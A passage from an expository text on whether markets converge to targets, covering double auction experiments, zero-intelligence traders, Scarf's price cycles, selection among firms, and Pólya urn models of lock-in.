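In Cournot's model, firms choose how much to make, and their total output determines the price. On a stock or commodity exchange, traders name the prices, and each knows only what a unit is worth to them. Many exchanges use some form of double auction, in which any buyer may announce a bid and any seller an offer at any time, everyone hears every announcement, and a trade happens as soon as somebody accepts a bid or offer. Double auctions provide the strongest laboratory evidence that competition can move a market towards an outcome that no participant chose or could have calculated.

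*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported ten market experiments, most with undergraduates as traders. Each buyer had a card with the highest price they could pay for a unit, and each seller had a card with the lowest price they could accept. In the first experiment, the eleven buyers' cards ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the eleven sellers' cards covered the same range. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so theory predicts six trades at that price. The traders could not work this out themselves because each knew only their own card.

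The cards alone do not guarantee this result. Smith pointed out that every buyer could instead trade with the seller whose card shows the same price. Those eleven trades would earn no one a profit, whereas the six predicted trades yield a total profit of $7.50. Prices averaged $1.80 in the first trading period and $2.03 in the fifth, and their typical distance from $2.00 shrank from 11.8 to 3.5 per cent of that price. In eight of the ten tests, prices moved strongly towards the predicted level.

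Edward Chamberlin had tried a similar experiment in 1948, but his participants walked around and bargained in pairs for only one trading period. Prices varied widely and traders missed many possible gains. Smith made every bid and offer public and repeated the period under the same conditions, so that traders could learn from earlier prices.

Smith also identified a quantity that the predicted price minimises. For any price p, add up the profit that buyers and sellers would make if everyone who wished to trade at p could do so. If D is the quantity demanded at each price and S the quantity supplied, the sum is

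R(p) = ∫ₚ^∞ D(x) dx + ∫₀ᵖ S(x) dx, with slope dR/dp = S(p) − D(p).

In the first test, R is $7.50 at a price of $2.00 and $8.50 at either $1.50 or $2.50. If the price rises whenever demand exceeds supply and falls whenever supply exceeds demand, it always moves in the direction that lowers R. If demand falls and supply increases as the price rises, R has only one minimum where the price can settle. R therefore plays the same role in this market as the potential P did for Cournot's firms.

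### Changes that Smith and others tried

In three tests, Smith gave buyers new cards partway through. This is a rule change rather than a perturbation, because it alters demand and can move the target. These tests show whether traders who have settled at one price can find another.

| Change | Predicted price, before and after | Average price just before | Average price in each later period |
|---|---|---|---|
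| Demand rises (test 5) | $3.13, then $3.45 | $3.12 | $3.68, $3.52 |
| Demand falls (test 6) | $10.75, then $8.75 | $10.90 | $9.14 |
| Demand falls (test 4) | $3.10 both times | $3.32 | $3.25, $3.30, $3.29 |

In test 5, the group that had converged most tightly overshot the new price badly before moving back towards it. The traders in test 6 adjusted promptly, although the class ended before they completed a second period. They had started far from their first target, averaging $5.29 in the opening period, and needed four periods to reach it.

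Prices in Test 4 did not settle at the predicted $3.10. Every seller's card showed that same amount, so none of them could make a profit at that price, and they all held out for about 20 cents more, even after demand fell. When Smith later repeated the design with real money, including a small payment for each trade, every trade in the third period was at exactly $3.10.

In test 8, Smith changed the rules of trading instead of the cards. At first only sellers could name prices, as in a shop. The average price was $2.50 in the first period, well above the predicted $2.25, then fell to $2.20 in the second and $2.12 in the next two. Buyers who had paid too much early on refused high offers afterwards. Once buyers could also make bids, the averages were $2.23 and $2.29. The test used only one group of students, but no other test failed to converge so clearly.

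None of the ten tests pushed the price away from its target while leaving both the cards and the rules unchanged. The evidence that prices return after a perturbation is therefore indirect and comes from markets that began far from the target. Price controls come closest to a direct test. In the laboratory, a ceiling above the equilibrium price lowers prices if it is imposed before the market has settled, even though it should make no difference because nobody needs to trade above the ceiling. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that such ceilings have no effect on prices if they are imposed after the market has settled.

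*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* examined markets in which the equilibrium divides the gains from trade very unequally. Prices still converged to the equilibrium when traders knew everyone's values and costs, so convergence does not depend on keeping them secret. When traders had market power, prices consistently moved away from the equilibrium.

Teachers have since repeated the basic experiment on a large scale. MobLab, a teaching platform, gives every class the same screens and trading rules. Its records, released in 2020, cover 9,023 periods of double auctions from ten countries and regions. In the most common version, five buyers and five sellers can each trade up to three units, and theory predicts 13 trades at a price between 110 and 114. Across the data, prices started about 15 per cent above equilibrium on average, and a curve fitted to the prices levels off at 1.7 per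 cent above it. Students made about 10 per cent fewer trades than theory predicts.

The classes did less well at realising the possible gains from trade, achieving 81.5 per cent of the maximum on average, with country averages from 72.7 per cent in England to 86.0 per cent in Spain. Most classes played only one or two periods, usually for no money. Extrapolating to 25 periods gives about 92 per cent. The price therefore appears to be a more reliable target than the full gains from trade, at least for beginners. The sample is large, but it leaves out the very unequal designs, which converge more slowly.

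### Traders who choose at random

Prices converge even among students who cannot calculate the equilibrium, which raises the question of how much skill convergence requires. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people with programs that chose their bids and offers at random. In one version, any price from 0 to 200 was equally likely. In the other, buyers could not bid more than a unit was worth to them, and sellers could not offer to sell below cost. Neither kind of program had any memory or tried to earn more.

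Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that traders realise. Duffy's 2006 survey gives averages of 78.3 per cent without the limit, 98.7 per cent with it and 97.6 per cent for human traders. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder recalls that the two researchers spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result, and found many bugs but none that changed it.

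Traders who are allowed to make losses are an easier baseline to defend than most, because they use the same auction but don't try to gain from it. Banning losses raises efficiency by about 20 percentage points over this baseline, and human intelligence adds nothing more. Prices behave differently. Within a trading period, the random traders' prices tend to settle, because the units with the highest values and lowest costs usually trade first and leave a narrower range of possible prices. The prices scatter again when the next period begins and those units return.

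Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that this is convergence. The median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 in their simulations of random traders, 1.70 in later periods with human traders, and 1.74 in a simple model in which traders learn from earlier bids and offers. Brewer and colleagues (2002) prevented the narrowing in an experiment by replacing each unit as soon as it was traded. Human traders' prices still tended to converge, but random traders' prices did not.

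Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, even the average price of random traders can differ substantially from the equilibrium, by an amount that probability theory predicts. Suppose that every buyer values a unit at 100, every seller has a cost of 50, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition between the sellers should bring the price down to 50. But random buyers bid between 0 and 100, and random sellers offer between 50 and 200. We draw one bid and one offer at a time, and they trade whenever the bid is at least as high as the offer, at whichever price came first. The average price is then 75 in every period. Yet efficiency reaches 100 per cent once every buyer has bought, because all the sellers have the same cost. Cliff and Bruten therefore gave their traders a simple form of learning, which brought the traders' performance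 significantly closer to the human data.

The random traders thus come close to one target set, the efficient allocations, but usually miss another, the equilibrium price. Whether the auction explains their efficiency depends on how one classifies the limit on losses. Gode and Sunder treat it as discipline that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that an exchange can stop buyers from spending money they do not have, but cannot stop them from overpaying, because it has no information about what a unit is worth to them. They therefore consider the limit a minimal form of rationality in the traders. This seems right, and Sunder's later account also describes traders who have the judgement to avoid losses. Avoiding losses still requires far less rationality than the profit maximisation that textbooks assume.

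The auction's rules also matter. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancels all outstanding bids and offers, so traders must draw new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this rule and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency. Learning slightly reduces efficiency with the rule but sharply improves it without the rule. Ladley describes an earlier study by Bollerslev and Domowitz in which keeping a longer list of unfilled orders made prices less volatile, even though the traders still had no memory.

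Random trading can also waste part of the possible gain, because a buyer who should not trade at the equilibrium price can displace one who should. In a simplified market with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of buyers and sellers who should not trade, Sunder puts the lowest expected efficiency at about 80 per cent. Van Boening and Wilcox (1996) studied sellers who pay a large cost only if they decide to produce, so entering is risky when they don't know who else will. Human traders were much less efficient there than in ordinary double auctions, and random traders did even worse.

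Random traders can nevertheless explain results that economists had attributed to strategy. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) used them to reproduce many of the effects of price controls that should not matter. A ceiling of 150 lowers average prices even if the equilibrium price is 80 and no trader responds to the ceiling, because it cuts off the top of the range from which sellers draw their offers.

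### Several markets at once

In all these experiments, traders exchange one good for money. In a whole economy, the price of one good affects the demand for others, and people's incomes depend on the prices of the things they own. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004) found in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* that random traders still reach efficient allocations with two goods. But Bosch-Domenech and Sunder, in a study that Ladley reviews, found that efficiency falls when traders can take part in several linked markets. With three goods, prices may never settle even if everyone behaves as textbook theory assumes.

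Herbert Scarf published the standard example in 1960. Three people each own one unit of a different good, here called bread, cheese and wine. The bread owner wants bread and cheese, the cheese owner wants cheese and wine, and the wine owner wants wine and bread, always in equal amounts. An auctioneer announces prices, raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus. Nobody trades until all three markets balance, which happens when the three prices are equal.

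Suppose that bread costs 2 and the other goods cost 1 each. The bread owner has 2 to spend, and a unit each of bread and cheese costs 3, so they ask for two-thirds of a unit of each. The cheese owner asks for half a unit each of cheese and wine, and the wine owner asks for a third of a unit each of wine and bread. Total demand is 1 unit of bread, 7/6 of cheese and 5/6 of wine. Bread is too expensive, but demand for it equals supply, so the auctioneer leaves its price alone, raises the price of cheese and lowers the price of wine. When cheese becomes the expensive good, the auctioneer raises the price of wine and lowers the price of bread for the same reason, so the high price passes from bread to cheese to wine and back to bread.

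If each price changes at a rate equal to excess demand, the sum of the squared prices and the product of the three prices both remain constant. The sum stays constant in any economy where people spend exactly what they earn, but the product does so because of the specifics of this example. Together, these constraints confine the prices to a closed loop around the equilibrium. A perturbation that changes the product puts prices on a different loop, with no tendency to return to the old one, just as a nudge puts Flint's satellite into a new orbit. No function like R can fall at every step, because the prices eventually return to where they started. The three people in this example take the announced prices as given, although Sunder attributes Scarf's result to strategic behaviour.

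Whether prices loop depends on who owns what. Suppose tastes and total quantities stay the same, but each person starts with the one good they do not want. At the same prices of 2, 1 and 1, demand for bread is now only two-thirds of a unit, so its price falls and the others rise. Prices then converge on the equilibrium they previously circled.

In 2004, Anderson, Plott, Shimomura and Granat tested whether prices would still circle the equilibrium if real trading replaced Scarf's fictional auctioneer. They ran his economy as a double auction, in which people traded at each price along the way. From period to period, average prices moved around the equilibrium in the direction that Scarf's model predicts. When the goods were distributed differently at the start, prices moved in the opposite direction, and with a third distribution, for which the theory predicts convergence, they converged.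 A laboratory session is too short to show that prices would circle for ever, but the experiment shows that the double auction, which works so well for one good, does not guarantee convergence for three.

General theory does not rule such economies out. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the standard assumptions about individual consumers imply only that an economy's excess demand changes continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices, and has a total value of zero across all markets. As long as no price is close to zero, any pattern with these properties is the excess demand of some economy with at least as many ordinary consumers as goods. The assumptions ensure that an equilibrium exists but leave open how many there are and whether prices approach any of them.

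These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. If a rise in one price always increases demand for every other good, the auctioneer's prices do converge. Scarf's example violates this condition because people consume the goods together, so a higher bread price reduces demand for wine. Claiming that prices across an economy move towards equilibrium therefore requires evidence about people's tastes and what they own, because self-interest alone does not guarantee convergence.

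### Whether a market has one ranking

Even when prices cycle, each voluntary trade makes both parties better off by their own judgement, so a series of trades moves up a partial ranking of outcomes. This ranking places one outcome above another if somebody prefers it and nobody objects. It doesn't rank two outcomes if switching between them would benefit one person and harm another. An individual with consistent preferences can compare any two outcomes, and the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and Nate Soares have argued about whether a market can too.

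Wentworth's argument, as Soares writes it up, begins with two traders, Alice and Bob. Alice cares twice as much about a given percentage change in her peppers as in her mushrooms, and Bob has the opposite preference. If a trader holds p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice wants to maximize p²m and Bob wants to maximize pm². The published figures swap the holdings at which the two stop trading, so this example uses different numbers. At a price of three peppers per mushroom, Alice stops trading when she has six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob stops when he has one and a half.

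Now an outsider offers six peppers for one mushroom. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 12 peppers and 2 mushrooms, accepting would leave her with 18 and 1. That would raise p²m from 288 to 324, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 3 peppers and 2 mushrooms, accepting would leave him with 9 and 1. That would lower pm² from 12 to 9, so he refuses. The market price is three peppers per mushroom in both cases, so knowing the price isn't enough to predict the answer, which depends on who holds the wealth.

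Soares replied that this only shows a poor choice of what to rank. A market could have preferences over who gets what instead of over total peppers and mushrooms. Giving peppers to Alice would then be a different outcome from giving them to Bob.

Wentworth answered with a pair of offers that specify who gets what. Under the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Under the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, though the two together would give Alice two extra peppers and leave Bob as he was. Nobody can drain resources from this market by leading it through a cycle of trades, but the market misses a guaranteed gain that a single agent with consistent preferences would take.

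Soares said intelligent traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper richer. Wentworth objected that this requires side trades at something other than the market price. Soares agreed, but expected traders to fight for such arrangements because they value the resources. He also gave a case without side trades, in which Alice and Bob are equally likely to be offered a deal where Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, or the reverse. If they know this in advance, they can agree to accept whichever offer comes.

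Wentworth said the argument had shifted his view, and later accepted it for markets of relatively intelligent agents while remaining unsure about less capable ones. He also doubted that an intelligence that began as a market of weak agents would choose to reorganise itself in this way. Soares granted that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding exploitation. He also granted that preferences alone do not determine how to divide a gain, so traders also need some shared idea of what is fair.

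Soares's reply works best when Alice and Bob know what each stands to gain and can rely on each other's promises. In the million-dollar case, whoever loses the dollar has to keep the agreement after learning that they will lose it. Private information is another obstacle. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit them, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. More intelligent traders would face the same limit unless their intelligence also let them verify what others report.

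Side contracts are trading rules too. Alice and Bob turn down both offers if they can only accept or refuse each one separately, but with the same tastes and holdings they accept both if a court will enforce a promise to share the gain. Convergence likewise depends on both the market and its trading rules. The students in Smith's eighth test kept the same cards throughout, and their prices moved to the predicted level only after buyers could bid.

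## Whether better firms displace worse ones

Gode and Sunder's random traders came close to an efficient market because they could not trade at a loss. Economists have long made a similar argument about whole industries. Firms that lose money close, so the survivors may come to behave as if they had worked out the most profitable course, even if none of them did. If so, an industry is an optimizing system, and its target set is the set of states in which only well-run firms are left.

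Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made this argument without assuming that managers know what they are doing. He thought the future too uncertain for anyone to maximise profit, because every choice has a range of possible results and nobody can tell which will occur. To survive, a firm only has to earn a profit, whether by skill or by luck. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving. If the petrol stations move to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again and the traffic shifts, although nobody has changed route.

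The same reasoning predicts that higher wages will reduce an industry's average number of workers per machine, even if every manager truthfully tells an interviewer that they never adjust their workforce to the wage. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine will have lower costs than their rivals at the higher wage, so they are more likely to survive.

In a passage from a 1953 essay, quoted by Evonomics, Milton Friedman argued that economists could treat firms as if they maximised their returns, just as expert billiard players shoot as if they had worked out the angles by formula. His reason was that firms whose conduct happens to fit that description prosper and expand, while the others shrink unless outsiders keep supplying them with money. *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary ideas about strategy and organisation, points out that Alchian claimed much less.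 To make a profit, a firm has to be better than its actual rivals, not as good as it could be, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing.

Alchian also doubted that trial and error would lead firms to the best possible method. A nearsighted grasshopper that only climbs can reach the top of one rock, but it may have to go down first to reach the top of the pile. Selection can pick out the best method firms have tried, but that may be far from the best one possible.

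Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, criticised Friedman's version. According to Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, Winter tried to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour maximisers. These circumstances are restrictive, because poor copying, the entry of new firms and changing conditions can each prevent it. A bakery that opens a second shop has to reproduce whatever made the first one profitable, and if it copies badly, its growth spreads some other method. New firms keep arriving with untried methods, so an industry can always contain inefficient firms even if each of them soon fails. A recipe that is profitable when flour is cheap may lose money when flour is expensive. If the price of flour swings faster than bakeries grow and shrink, no recipe remains the most profitable for long enough to take over the industry.

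Alchian recognized some of these obstacles but was more optimistic about bad copying, since a firm that imitates a rival imperfectly sometimes finds something better. Determining how much these obstacles matter requires a way to measure selection.

### Splitting the change in an industry's productivity

George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that separates selection from everything else that changes a population's average. For an industry, let z be a firm's output per worker and w the factor by which its workforce grows from one year to the next. The average productivity of the industry, z̄, then changes by

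Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄,

where each firm counts in proportion to its workforce in the first year, E is the average and w̄ is the average growth factor. The covariance is positive if productive firms grow faster than unproductive ones. The other term collects the changes in productivity inside firms. The equation holds for any set of continuing firms, because it is a matter of arithmetic. A firm that closes has w = 0, while new firms need a term of their own.

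Take two firms with 100 workers each:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, year 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Output per worker, year 1 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Workers, year 2 | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Output per worker, year 2 | 62 | 44 | 53.9 |

Firm A starts 10 units above the average, and its growth factor of 1.1 is 0.1 above the average, so the product of its two deviations is 1. Firm B starts 10 units below the average, and its growth factor is 0.1 below, so its product is also 1. The covariance is the average of the two products, which is 1. Firm A improves by 2 and firm B by 4, which contributes (1.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4)/2 = 2.9. The covariance and this contribution add up to 3.9, which equals the actual change.

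Most economists use a close variant of this formula. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) weight each firm's improvement by its average share of employment over the two years, and each change in share by the firm's average productivity. Here the "within" part is 0.525 × 2 + 0.475 × 4 = 2.95 and the "between" part is 0.05 × 61 − 0.05 × 42 = 0.95. By either method, about a quarter of the growth comes from workers moving to the better firm.

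The covariance would be the same if firm B had shrunk because of a fire, so a positive value is not yet evidence that A grew because it was better. Theories of selection add that claim. In the simplest of them, the replicator equation, a firm's share grows in proportion to its lead over the industry average:

Δsᵢ = k sᵢ(zᵢ − z̄).

In Price's version, the between part is then k times the variance of productivity, so selection is fastest when firms' productivity differs most and stops when all firms are equally productive. In the example, the variance is 100 and k is 0.01. If A's productivity stayed at 60, B's stayed at 40 and k did not change, A's share of the workers would rise from 50 to 55 per cent in the first year and pass 95 per cent in the fourteenth.

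### What happens in manufacturing

Real industries contain gaps as large as the one between A and B. Chad Syverson found that in narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five to one in China and India. In the data that Dosi and colleagues used, a firm one standard deviation above the mean in a typical British industry produced more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it.

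With gaps this wide, even a small k would shift a lot of business to the better firms. Dosi and colleagues looked for this shift among 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, mostly between 2000 and 2007.

| | France | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,371 | 7,296 | 10,428 | 3,049 |
| Productivity growth due to changing shares | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |
| Variation in sales growth that productivity explains | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |

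The percentages are for the median industry. Nearly all productivity growth took place inside firms, and in many German industries workers moved on balance to less productive firms. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, the more market-oriented economies, than in France. No particular industry stood out across the four countries either. In textiles, changing shares accounted for 57 per cent of the growth in France but had a negative effect in the other three countries.

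Employment is an imperfect measure of success, since an efficient firm may win customers without hiring, so Dosi and colleagues also examined sales. The bottom row of the table shows more apparent support for selection, but this is because sales growth was associated with rising productivity. A steady productivity lead, which should matter most in the replicator equation, explained close to nothing. Sales growth was about two percentage points higher for a firm 10 per cent more productive than its rivals this year, but about two points lower for a firm that had been 10 per cent more productive last year. The two effects cancel for a firm that was ahead in both years.

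Even the link with rising productivity may partly be an artefact. When a large order arrives, a firm sells more and its existing staff produce more value per head, even though its methods have not changed. Dosi and colleagues tested for effects of growth on later productivity and concluded that any bias would make selection look stronger than it is. In averages over periods of about four years, which smooth out such orders, productivity explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in growth. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues, 2010), an earlier comparison of French and Italian firms, found that efficient firms were persistently more profitable, but that efficiency and profit were both only weakly related to growth. This is a problem for Friedman's argument, which depends on profitable firms expanding.

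Dosi and colleagues suggest that the industries in their data are defined too broadly. Fiat and Ferrari both make cars, but a small Fiat does not compete with a Ferrari, so there is no reason to expect the more productive company to take the other's customers. Selection could be strong within each segment but not show up in the industry as a whole. If Fiat became more productive, it would still win sales from other makers of small cars, which would explain why changes in productivity matter when levels do not. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require data on individual products.

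Most studies lack data on how many units a plant makes, so they measure productivity by revenue, which mixes efficiency with price. Suppose one concrete plant makes 100 loads per worker and sells them at 1.00 each, while another makes only 80 but can charge 1.30 because it has no rival nearby. The less efficient plant has the higher revenue per worker, 104 compared with 100. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) uses data on units produced for eleven US products, including bread, coffee and ready-mixed concrete, from 1977 to 1997.

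Efficient plants tended to charge less, so measuring plants by revenue understated their advantage. After separating efficiency from price, Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and strong demand both helped plants survive, that demand mattered more, and that earlier studies had understated both effects. Selection in these industries therefore ranks plants by something closer to profitability than to physical efficiency, and a plant can rank higher because it has no competitor in its county.

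### Where reallocation is strong

Economists who think reallocation is powerful can reply that Dosi and colleagues did not measure it where it is strongest. Their data do not distinguish a firm that closed from one that stopped reporting, so they could not count entry and exit, even though about half of new firms close within five years. Leaving out firms with fewer than 20 employees probably hides more selection, because among the remaining firms, reallocation accounted for a larger part of productivity growth in small and medium-sized firms than in large ones in 18 of 20 British industries and 10 of 11 American ones. In France and Germany, the industries split almost evenly.

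Retailing is the most striking case. Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that nearly all productivity growth in US shops during the 1990s came from productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. Much of this replacement happened inside companies, when a chain opened one shop and shut another. In those cases, better shops displaced worse ones because a head office had compared them, which is a different mechanism from the one in Alchian's argument.

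Another reply is based on how business is distributed among firms at a given time, rather than how it moves from year to year. Eric Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Stefano Scarpetta reported in 2013 that productivity in US manufacturing was about 50 log points (roughly 65 per cent) higher than it would be if firm size were unrelated to productivity. In western Europe the figure was 20 to 30 log points. In the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe it was near zero when their transition to markets began and rose substantially during the 1990s.

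These findings are compatible with only a little business moving to more productive firms each year, since small shifts can build up over decades. Part of the American figure may also arise because being large makes firms more productive. The rise in eastern Europe is harder to explain that way because it followed the end of central planning. It is the best evidence here that market competition moves business towards more productive firms.

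### Telling selection from luck

Firms can also grow to very different sizes when none is better than another. In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's expected growth rate does not depend on its size. In the simplest version of Gibrat's law, each year's growth is an independent random draw. Later research found that the law holds only roughly. Small firms that survive tend to grow faster than large ones, and their growth varies more. But growth is hard to predict, and in the French data the standard deviation of annual growth within an industry was about 20 percentage points.

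If a thousand identical firms grew at random with that much variation, then after 20 years a firm one standard deviation above the middle would be six times as large as a firm one standard deviation below it. This difference would be due to drift, even though it would be easy to find reasons for the large firms' success afterward. Under Gibrat's law, then, a spread of sizes, or a few very large firms, is not evidence of selection. Selection could still be occurring, because growth that is unrelated to size could still depend on efficiency.

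Long survival is also weak evidence that a firm is better than its competitors. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, around a hundred pairs are still playing. If players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so people are still playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and to judge whether it did, we would need to know how many firms started out with it.

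*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) analyses a market in which one can calculate both selection and luck exactly. In a simple version, a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One trader believes this, and the other believes the coin is fair. Each starts with 50 and, every round, bets all their wealth on the two outcomes in proportion to their beliefs. In the first round, the accurate trader puts 30 on heads and 20 on tails, and the other puts 25 on each. If the coin lands heads, they divide the 100 staked in the ratio 30 to 25, so the accurate trader has 54.5.

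Each head multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02

a round, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. After 100 rounds the average gain is 2 and the standard deviation, which grows with the square root of the number of rounds, is also 2. The worse forecaster is still ahead if 55 or fewer of the 100 tosses are heads.

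| Rounds | Chance that the worse forecaster is ahead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 400 | 2% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% |

In the long run the accurate trader owns almost all the wealth. The price of a claim that pays 1 on heads starts at 0.55, the wealth-weighted average of the two beliefs, and ends at 0.60. Blume and Easley point out that wealth moves between traders exactly as probability moves between hypotheses when a statistician updates by Bayes' rule. But in this example the price can settle only at a probability that one of the traders believed at the start. If the two traders had believed 50 and 55 per cent, the price would have settled at 0.55.

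Their general theorem says which traders vanish. It scores each trader by

log β − I,

where β measures patience and I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth. Anyone whose score is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing. Attitudes to risk drop out, within the theorem's assumptions, but patience does not. The divergence for the trader who thinks the coin is fair is only 0.02. If that trader consumes 2 per cent of their wealth each round and the accurate one consumes 5 per cent, the worse forecaster wins and the price settles at 0.50. So this market, like the concrete plants, climbs a ranking that only partly reflects the quality one might have expected it to reward.

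The theorem also requires complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome. If nobody sells claims on the coin, the accurate trader can't profit from knowing its odds. In incomplete markets, traders with false beliefs can survive indefinitely and keep affecting prices, even if they are impatient. One reason is that beliefs affect how much people save as well as what they bet on, so a trader who overrates the only available investment may save more and end up richer. Firms are much closer to the incomplete case. A baker with a better oven can't trade claims on its success with people who doubt it, and can grow only as fast as profits and bank loans allow.

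Luck also matters for longer among firms than in the coin game. Suppose that better firms grow two percentage points a year faster than worse ones, and that each firm's growth varies at random by the 20 points seen in France. After 25 years, the better of two firms that began at the same size is larger only 64 per cent of the time, and the expected gap would take 200 years to reach one standard deviation. A researcher with 1,000 such pairs could detect the advantage in a single year, because averaging removes most of the noise. To tell selection from luck, a researcher therefore needs many firms, ranked by a quality measured before they grew. The history of one industry leader isn't enough, and a statistically clear effect across an industry may have little influence on which of two firms ends up larger.

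### How far industries narrow, and how fast

If selection were pushing industries into a small target set, the gap between their best and worst firms should shrink. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal of the OECD found the opposite in manufacturing between 2001 and 2013. Output per worker rose by 2.8 per cent a year at the world's most productive firms and by about 0.6 per cent at the rest, which widened the gap by roughly 30 per cent. The leading group did not always contain the same firms, so this does not show that individual leaders pulled away, but it is still evidence against industries converging on their most efficient firms.

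Winter's point about changing conditions explains much of this. In US data, a plant's productivity lead over its industry typically shrinks to between 60 and 80 per cent of its size within a year. If firm A's lead over firm B fades at the slower of these rates, A's share of the workforce levels off at about 73 per cent instead of reaching 95 per cent in fourteen years. At the faster rate, it levels off at about 62 per cent. Both figures keep k at 0.01, which is generous. Changing shares accounted for a quarter of productivity growth in the example, but for a tenth or less in the median industries of all four countries.

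Within a decade, the mix of firms in a manufacturing industry hardly shifts towards the efficient ones. Competition favours profitable plants more clearly, mainly because unprofitable plants are more likely to close, but new firms and new mistakes keep replacing the inefficiency that closures remove. Selection has more effect when one group of firms keeps a large advantage for a long time. In American steel, small mills that melt scrap in electric furnaces took business from the old integrated works for decades, and the works could not copy them without building different plants. Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker attributed a third of the industry's productivity growth from 1963 to 2002 to this displacement. The new mills also forced the old producers to compete harder with one another, which moved business to the better ones.

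## Songs and technical standards that win because they are popular

With many products, each new user makes the product more attractive to the next, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. A telephone network is more useful when more people are on it, engineers learn from the machines already in use, and newcomers use download counts to choose which song to try first. Under increasing returns, one good year makes another more likely, so an early accident can decide the outcome. Luck alone can also make identical firms grow to very different sizes, even though one good year does not then make another more likely.

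### A share that chance chooses

The simplest model is a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each ball stands for a user, and each newcomer copies a user picked at random.

After the first draw, the urn holds two balls of one colour and one of the other, so the second draw matches the first with probability 2/3. Two draws therefore give two reds with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, two whites with the same probability, and one of each with the remaining 1/3. In general, any particular order of k reds and n − k whites has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the chance of exactly k reds in n draws is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. In 99 draws, for example, exactly three reds and exactly fifty reds each have probability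 1/100.

As the urn fills, the share of red balls settles, because each new ball changes the proportions less. But across many urns, the final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Nothing holds the share where it settles. If 37 of 100 balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is still 37 per cent. If someone adds 100 white balls, the share drops to 18.5 per cent and has no tendency to recover. The urn's share is therefore a case of drift, even though it becomes steadier with time.

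A different rule for adding balls can give the urn a target:

| Rule | Chance of adding red, with 60 red and 40 white balls | Long-run share of red |
|---|---|---|
| Add the opposite colour to the ball drawn | 40% | One half |
| Add the same colour as the ball drawn | 60% | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Add a colour with a chance proportional to the square of its number of balls | 69% | 0 or 1 |

Under the first rule, the colour that is behind tends to catch up, so every urn ends half red. Under the last rule, the leading colour's share tends to grow until nearly all the balls are that colour. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses an urn with this stronger feedback to describe how one typewriter keyboard displaced the others.

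### Two technologies and the order of arrival

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer technology B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each user of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers.

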